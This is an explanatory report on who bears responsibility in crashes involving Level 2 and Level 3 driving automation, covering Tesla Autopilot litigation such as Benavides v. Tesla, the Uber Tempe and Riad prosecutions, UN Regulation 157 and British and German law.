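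A driver can be wrong about whether the automation is on, a mistake researchers call mode confusion. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes a driver in a Tesla Model X who thought Autopilot was still on. The experimenter asked the driver to turn it back on, and the driver then remembered having probably turned it off.

Autopilot's design made an accidental override more likely. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted the driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched off. In the other companies' systems that it tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered, for example around a pothole, and then resumed by itself. A Tesla driver had to notice that Autosteer had switched off and turn it on again. NHTSA also thought the resistance could discourage drivers from helping to steer at all.

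### A takeover within one second

A fatal crash in China shows how little a fast takeover can achieve. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with Xiaomi's driver-assistance system, Navigate on Autopilot, switched on. It hit a concrete barrier in a roadwork zone and caught fire, killing the three students inside.

Xiaomi soon published some of the car's data. The driver had switched on the system less than 20 minutes earlier, and the car had given alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025). Pandayoo gives this timeline of the last few seconds:

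| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:44:24 p.m. | The car warns of an obstacle |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal to 31 percent |
| 10:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal is at 38 percent |
| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, much faster than the average in experiments. The car travelled about 32 metres in that time. How much the driver could still have slowed it depends on when it hit the barrier. If the impact came one second after the takeover, the barrier was only about 60 metres away at the time of the warning, and even with firm braking the car would have hit it at more than 90 km/h. If the impact came three seconds after the takeover, as KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports,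 the distance was about 120 metres. A car braking at 6 m/s² would have needed 119 metres to stop, including the 32 metres before the takeover, so the driver might just have been able to stop.

Accounts also differ on who ended the automated driving. Pandayoo and KrASIA say the driver took over, whereas AFP (2025) reports that Xiaomi said the car had issued a warning and "handed control to the driver". The driver may have chosen to intervene after seeing the danger or hearing the warning, or the car may have handed back control with far too little time to respond. All these accounts rely on the manufacturer's data, and the police were still investigating when they were published.

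In either case, who was driving at impact matters less than whether the driver could have seen the roadworks earlier and why the car had not slowed for them. The crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

### Inattentive drivers, or a design that invites inattention

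Tesla holds that supervision is the driver's job. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed to recall about two million cars, Tesla calls the driver "the operator of the vehicle", responsible for keeping attention on the road and hands on the wheel. It describes the problem as driver misuse, which its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent" in certain circumstances. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

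Much of the evidence supports Tesla's argument that drivers played a part in these crashes. Most of the hazards that NHTSA could time were visible long enough for drivers to avoid them, and Tesla warned drivers in its manuals to watch for them. After the NTSB's report on the Culver City crash, Tesla said that its system "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" (Fortune, 2019). It also argued that drivers were safer with Autopilot. At the time of the recall, it cited one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million miles without, according to EV inFocus' *Tesla to recall 2mn vehicles*. But Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Even if a fair comparison favoured Tesla, it would not show that Tesla monitored drivers well enough.

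In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA blamed the combination of driver and design. It concluded that Tesla paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. The agency thought this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. It also called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems and objected to the name Autopilot because the name suggests that the driver is not in control.

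Both explanations can be true, since a driver can be careless in a car that makes carelessness easy. NHTSA's strongest evidence for a design problem is that drivers crashed without reacting even though they had met Tesla's own test of engagement. If those drivers had ignored a long series of warnings, it would be much easier to blame them alone. The comparison with other companies is weaker evidence. NHTSA compared the systems' features and the circumstances of their crashes. It had no reliable crash rate for each system, because Tesla's wireless data and other companies' customer reports capture different crashes.

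Tesla's remedy made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on drivers' attention. Drivers who repeatedly fail those checks can lose access to the feature. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But the agency had doubts about the remedy from early on. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a new inquiry on the day the old one closed, lists 20 crashes since the update. It also notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse.

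The twenty crashes cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because NHTSA did not report how far the updated cars had travelled. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still crashed, which is a more general reason to doubt that the update worked. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should build automation that does not rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

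## Who is held responsible when the driver was meant to supervise?

NHTSA could blame both the driver and the design for Autopilot crashes without deciding who should pay or be punished. Courts have to decide that, and they usually start with the driver. The law treats the person supervising a Level 2 system as the driver, so if the car runs a stop sign, that person is responsible for the offence even if the software was steering. Evidence against a driver is also easy to get, since a phone record or a remark to a police officer may be enough. A claim against the manufacturer takes engineers, software logs and often years of litigation.

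Some laws leave little room to hold anyone but the driver responsible. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that India's Motor Vehicles Act assumes there is always a human driver. They expect the driver to be blamed, even if a faulty software update caused the crash, unless the driver can prove otherwise.

### How a manufacturer can share liability

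A crash can have several causes, so a driver's carelessness does not automatically protect the manufacturer. In Florida, the manufacturer can be liable if a defect was a substantial cause of the injury. The driver's carelessness may even be part of the claim if the manufacturer should have foreseen it and designed for it.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For a Level 2 system, the alternative might be a camera that checks where the driver is looking, or geofencing, which prevents the system from working on unsuitable roads.

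An injured person can also claim that the warnings were inadequate. Manufacturers do not have to warn of obvious dangers, and every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. But it may be less obvious that a system that usually slows for other cars will not slow for one parked across its path.

A claim over misleading marketing is harder for a bystander to bring, because the claimant generally must have relied on what the company said, which a buyer may have done but a pedestrian has not. A pedestrian can still use the advertising as evidence of what ordinary buyers expect the car to do.

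### The Key Largo crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved all of these claims. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering.

The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. He later dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel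 Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction.

The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off, showing a visual alert but recording no reason. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

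A central dispute was whether McGee had "overridden" Autopilot. Both sides agreed that he had never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had suspended the car's automatic emergency braking and Autopilot's control of speed. The driver in Katy, by comparison, had the pedal fully down.

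McGee's statements helped both sides. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later testified that watching for stop signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that is 11 seconds of travel. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed about 350 feet to stop. But McGee also said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

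In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the night of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use. According to the manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still switch it on along Card Sound Road.

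### The missing crash data

The hacker who recovered the crash data was looking for a "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car's cameras had detected. According to court records described by Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the file to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably also deleted the server copy.

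About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired the hacker, who goes by greentheonly online. Tesla had proposed powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The hacker objected that this could start a software update and overwrite the file. He worked from a copy and within minutes found the key data, along with a record that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

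Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied hiding anything. He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to, because the file showed McGee would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be accidental. Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering the data.

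The episode probably mattered to the jury, as an unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui. It has little bearing on whether Autopilot was defective, but it is important because the police and the victims' families went without the best evidence for five years.

### What the two sides argued

Tesla argued mainly that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and admitted that watching it was his job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign.

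The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee had been careless, but argued that Tesla had made such carelessness likely by selling a system that did much of the driving, monitored drivers poorly and worked on roads it was not designed for. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, said that McGee had become complacent and confused about what the car could do. Another, Alan Moore, said that Tesla could have locked him out of the system for a week after repeated lockouts, and that the car should have warned him or braked once it detected the obstacles.

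Of these proposals, automatic braking is more convincing than an alarm, because it might have saved a life when an alarm would have done very little. The video made from the recovered data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away. If the car had sounded an alarm then, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to brake would still have hit the Tahoe at about 57 mph. If the car had immediately braked firmly on its own, it would have hit at about 27 mph, and emergency braking might just have stopped it in time.

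Tesla answered that no 2019 car could have braked for a vehicle parked sideways in the dark. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. Bloom excluded his daytime tests because they were too unlike the crash, but allowed night-time tests at about 60 mph. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and the cars behind might then hit it.

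That is a real drawback, but it applies only to braking. Geofencing and camera-based monitoring do not make a car brake unnecessarily. The plaintiffs say General Motors already used geofencing to restrict its Super Cruise system, so the technology existed in 2019. The Chamber replies that few cars had it and ordinary buyers did not expect it. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by what was technically possible when the product was made, so an important question is whether one competitor's use of geofencing is enough to make it a reasonable alternative.

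Causation is the weaker part of the plaintiffs' argument. Geofencing would have switched off Autopilot on Card Sound Road, but McGee could still have sped and reached for his phone. He plausibly would not have leaned down to the floor if he had known nothing was steering the car. But Cummings had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

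### Why two claims reached the jury and two did not

In June 2025, Bloom let the design-defect claim go to trial because both McGee and Tesla could have been substantial causes of the crash. At that stage, the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that McGee would have crashed anyway.

Bloom also allowed the claim of inadequate warning. Tesla argued that the danger of distracted driving was obvious. Bloom thought the question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. She thought reasonable people could disagree about that, partly because of Autopilot's name and Elon Musk's public claims about its safety. The car's display had told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel, but not that he could be killed or injured if he didn't, so she considered the messages closer to instructions than warnings.

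The manual did mention death and serious injury, but McGee had not read it. In Florida that would normally defeat the claim, since a better-worded warning makes no difference to someone who never sees it. The plaintiffs argued that the electronic manual was hard to find on the touchscreen, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

She dismissed the other two claims. The plaintiffs had no evidence of a manufacturing defect, because McGee's car was built just as Tesla had planned. They also could not sue for negligent misrepresentation, since neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said.

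### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's 33 percent share, so the jury must have valued the total losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so most of the $243 million total does not reflect Tesla's share of the fault.

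Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Among other things, it objected to the evidence about the missing data, Musk's statements and other crashes. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused in a ruling made public in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so Bloom's February ruling is the latest decision on the verdict. The appeals court could reverse it.

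The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida law generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the limit should be based only on its share of the compensatory damages, about $43 million. The $200 million punitive award would be well within a limit based on the full $129 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

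| Outcome for punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---:|---:|
| The jury's award stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's compensatory share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $43 million | $85 million |
| None | $0 | $43 million |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful inventions. Electrek replies that such awards finally make a company pay for overselling its driver assistance, and that a cap would greatly weaken them.

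Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company's share of the fault is a separate question from whether it acted recklessly, and a company with a third of the fault may still have been reckless. The better objection is that Tesla's conduct did not meet Florida's standard for punitive damages against a carmaker, which requires a disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

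### Cases that Tesla won or settled

In another Florida case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a state appeals court refused in February 2025 to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages over an Autopilot crash. The court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and held that Tesla could not be punished for leaving out technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

Bloom declined to follow that decision. She noted that the *Banner* court had ruled at an early stage, without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs had the NTSB's 2017 recommendation that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and evidence that Tesla could do so. If the Eleventh Circuit finds the two cases more alike than she did, the $200 million award will be hard to defend.

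Tesla has also won before juries. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, cleared the company in the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury decided, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

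The Riverside plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that the software had malfunctioned. In *Benavides*, both sides accepted that Autopilot was at least partly engaged, and the plaintiffs challenged its design, so they could win even if it had worked as Tesla intended. The victims there were also bystanders who had neither chosen nor supervised the system. Two verdicts are too few to show which difference mattered most, but an argument about design is clearly easier to make when nobody has to prove what the software did in the last second.

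Since the Florida verdict, Tesla has settled other cases instead of taking them to a jury. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports two settlements that year, one in June over a pedestrian's death involving FSD and another disclosed in September. The second was over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who was killed in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck on a California freeway at about 70 mph. His brother was seriously injured.

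In that case the judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, and according to IT之家 he considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. The dead man had owned the car, so his family, unlike the bystanders in Florida, could argue that he had believed what Tesla said about it. The terms are confidential.

### Two drivers in criminal court

In the two best-known criminal cases, prosecutors charged only the person in the driving seat. The first defendant was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver for an ADS that Uber was testing. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the modified Volvo she was in hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show.

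The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not correctly predict her path. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from her. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

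The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

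Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the show, not watching it, and had been looking at work messages. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

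The second case involved an ordinary motorist, Kevin Aziz Riad. On 29 December 2019, his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had detected a hand on the wheel, but the data showed that nobody had pressed the brake in the six minutes before the crash.

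Riad first pleaded not guilty but later changed his plea to no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. In June 2023, he received two years of probation, and a judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

Drivers are much easier to prosecute than companies. Prosecutors can use a phone log to show that a driver was not watching the road. To convict a company, they generally have to link a crime to the decisions of particular people, who may each have known only part of the risk. Singh and Singh describe one theory under which someone who creates or programs an AI system could be criminally liable for harm that was a foreseeable result of their work. The NTSB's findings on Uber show what such a case might look like, but no jury has heard it. Both drivers' cases ended in pleas, so no jury decided how far automation excuses a driver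 who stops paying attention.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. This may be what happens to drivers who were meant to supervise. Her term compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

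Elish developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread the state of a valve partly because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had told the valve to close, not whether it had closed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude lost control of the aircraft. In both cases, official and public accounts focused on human error, although the design had left people to handle a failure they were poorly placed to understand.

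The Tempe case fits this description best. Uber chose the software, the one-second delay and the number of people in the car, but only Vasquez faced charges. People are bad at watching a system that hardly ever needs them, which was her job. Still, she had more control than the pilots or the plant operators. She had a brake pedal and, according to the NTSB, probably enough time to use it. She also chose to stream a show, although Uber had made inattention more likely.

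The idea fits Riad's case less well, because he was not an employee working under conditions set by a company, and an attentive driver would have noticed that the car had gone from a freeway to a city street without slowing to a safe speed. It does help explain why Autopilot's design played no part in the outcome. The system accepted a hand on the wheel as evidence of attention, and it had not detected a problem with Riad.

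*Benavides* is the clearest evidence against the crumple zone theory as a general rule. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to the manufacturer and imposed heavy punitive damages, even though the driver had admitted fault in a recorded call. But to get that result, the plaintiffs needed four years of litigation, several experts and a hacker, and had to turn down a settlement. When families can't do this, or reasonably prefer to settle, the driver's conviction may be the only public finding of fault. So the theory seems to describe criminal cases better than civil ones, perhaps because a civil jury can divide the blame, while a criminal jury can only convict or acquit the person on trial.

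### The case for blaming the driver

Many people would say that these drivers were simply at fault. A licensed driver who switches on a Level 2 system has agreed to watch the road, and that agreement means little if they can blame the manufacturer when they break it. McGee knew that the car would not stop for signs, and the system had locked him out 23 times for not paying enough attention. Most of the blame went to him, and it is hard to argue that this was wrong.

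Deterrence also supports this view. Drivers who expect the manufacturer to take the blame have less reason to put down their phones. A manufacturer that has to pay for every driver's recklessness may raise prices or remove a feature that careful drivers use safely, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls an "innovation tax". But liability also deters companies. Tesla could see McGee's lockouts in its data and could have changed the software for every driver at once, whereas the threat of prosecution has to work on each driver separately and seems to have had little effect on McGee.

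How much a driver is to blame for failing to supervise depends on why they failed. A driver who picks up a phone has chosen to do something almost anyone can avoid. A driver is less to blame if they were watching the road with both hands on the wheel but did not realise in time that the car was not going to brake, as happened in Volvo's experiments. People cannot supervise perfectly for hours, even if they have promised to. A court that treated both drivers alike would punish the second for a limitation that the manufacturer knew about and could have designed for.

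## Who is responsible when the car may drive itself and then asks for help?

Unlike the drivers in the cases above, a person using a Level 3 system may look away until the car issues a transition demand. If the car crashes soon afterwards, a court needs to know when the duty to drive returned.

If the duty came back as soon as an alert sounded, a manufacturer could shift the blame to its customer by sounding one half a second before impact. If it came back only when the person took the wheel, someone who ignored the alert would be better off than someone who responded. A workable rule has to give the person some time to take over and require the car to keep driving safely until that time is up.

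### What UN Regulation 157 requires of the car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

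The car must issue a transition demand in these situations, among others:

| Situation | When the car must issue the demand |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough to stop by itself before the event |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detecting it |
| A failure that affects the system | Immediately |
| The person leaves the driving seat | After slightly more than one second |
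| The person unbuckles the seat belt | Immediately |
| The person seems unable to respond, for example because they are asleep | After no more than 15 seconds of warnings |
| The person presses a pedal or switches on the indicator, beyond a threshold that filters out accidents | Immediately |

The system treats a person as available only if it has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement.

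After the demand, the system has to keep driving. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the alert must become more insistent and include something the person can feel.

If the person still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and comes to a stop, in its own lane if it cannot reach anywhere safer. The manoeuvre may begin at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power.

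The system switches off if the person takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive, for example from their gaze. It also switches off if they steer firmly enough, or hold the wheel while overriding the system with a pedal. Just touching the wheel does not end the demand. Once the system is off, the car must not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. This prevents the confusion behind many Autopilot crashes, in which the steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on.

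The system must still deal with hazards after it issues a transition demand. If only braking at 5 m/s² or more can prevent a collision, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires it to detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. A person has ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, so the system can't rely on them to avoid an obstacle it has only just detected.

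Regulation 157 sets conditions for approving a car and leaves drivers' duties to national law. A broader regulation may soon replace it for many new cars. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of a draft regulation on automated driving systems. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. Under a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 157 would not apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

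### A crash at 4 seconds and a crash at 14 seconds

Suppose a car approved under Regulation 157 is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) while the person in the driver's seat reads. The lane markings disappear at a roadwork zone, and the car issues a transition demand. A maintenance truck is stopped in the lane 120 metres ahead. The person does nothing, the car does not slow down, and it hits the truck after 4 seconds.

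The system was still driving, and the person had at least six seconds left to take over. At this speed the regulation requires the car to detect an obstacle from about 106 metres, and braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in 90 metres. On a dry road with the truck in plain view, the crash is strong evidence that the system did not perform as its approval required. It would be weaker evidence if another car had cut in and braked hard just in front, because the regulation allows for some collisions that the system cannot avoid.

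Now suppose the truck is 388 metres ahead and the person ignores every alert. After ten seconds the car begins to brake at 4 m/s². It hits the truck four seconds later, still moving at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h.

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Speed | Distance to the truck |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 s | Issues the demand and keeps driving | 108 km/h | 388 m |
| 4 s | Has escalated the alert | 108 km/h | 268 m |
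| 10 s | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre | 108 km/h | 88 m |
| 14 s | Hits the truck | 50 km/h | 0 m |

This time the person is clearly at fault too. Someone who braked firmly even at the ten-second mark could have stopped in 75 metres. But the system should have detected the truck at about 9.4 seconds and made an emergency stop, so the crash happened only because both failed.

The car could also have done everything right. If there had been no truck and a van had hit the slowing car from behind at 14 seconds, the car would have been following the regulation by stopping in a live lane because the person had not responded.

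The hardest case for a court is one where a person looks up at 3.5 seconds and grabs the wheel, which switches off the system half a second before impact. The car's record must include the demand, the reason for it and the takeover, but its clock only has to be accurate to within one second. That is enough to distinguish 4 seconds from 14, but not to measure the half-second. If two events have the same timestamp, the record must at least show which came first.

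### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets detailed rules for these cases. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control an authorised car but is not controlling it because its automated feature is engaged.

A user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds. This immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so it would not protect someone who was drunk or had no licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or anyone who deliberately interferes with the car's equipment to make the feature work where it should not.

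The immunity ends when the transition period ends. Section 7 of the Act, *Transition demands* (2024), does not fix the period in seconds. It requires the government to set rules that give the person long enough to prepare and take control, and that ensure users with disabilities can perceive the demand. The car must drive safely and legally throughout the period, give another alert when it ends, and deal safely with a person who has not responded.

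If the period were ten seconds, the person in the first crash would be immune. In the second crash the immunity would have expired, and the law would treat them like any driver who was reading while their car approached a truck. A conviction for careless driving would be likely but not automatic, because the immunity survives if the crash results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. The person only has to produce enough evidence to raise that point, and prosecutors then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The missed emergency stop would give the defence substantial evidence.

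The Act also covers the person who takes the wheel at 3.5 seconds. They are no longer the user-in-charge, but they remain immune from criminal liability for what results from the car's earlier driving, unless their own conduct after taking over fell below that of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. They could do little wrong in half a second, except perhaps press the accelerator, so a last-second handback does not remove that immunity.

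A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. That will usually require the car's data, which the manufacturer may be best able to retrieve.

### Which British rules already apply

None of this yet protects anyone in an ordinary private car, because the government cannot authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply to run pilot taxi and bus services, according to Zenzic (2026), an organisation that promotes self-driving technology. The government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) covers services without a safety driver, so those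 cars would not depend on a passenger taking over.

An older law on compensation does apply. Since April 2021, *Automated vehicles*, the first part of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, has required the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, according to *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries, but a court may reduce the payment if they were partly to blame.

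Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The car meets that definition at 4 seconds, but an insurer could argue that it no longer does at 14 seconds, because the ignored demand meant somebody needed to monitor it. The argument would matter little to a roadworker in the truck, because motor insurance normally pays a careless driver's victims anyway, but it would matter to the person in the car, since ordinary liability insurance does not pay drivers for injuries they cause to themselves.

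The 2018 Act covers only cars on an official list. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should qualify, after a review of matters such as British traffic rules and access to the car's data. The government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* says drivers of listed cars may stop monitoring the road in some circumstances. Listing does not give them the immunity in the 2024 Act, so until authorisation begins, a driver who stops monitoring the road is better protected against the costs of a crash than against prosecution.

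### Germany, Japan and Florida

Germany and the UK legislated early. Taeihagh and Lim (2018) found in *Governing autonomous vehicles* that most other countries they studied had acknowledged the liability problem but had not adopted specific measures.

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the traffic while a highly automated system drives, if they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without undue delay when the system asks, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer exist, even if the car has given no alert. The Act requires the car to leave "sufficient" time for a handback but does not give a number of seconds, so a German court would have to decide whether four seconds without a response was undue delay. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 would help the driver's case, but fourteen seconds without a response would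 be very hard to excuse.

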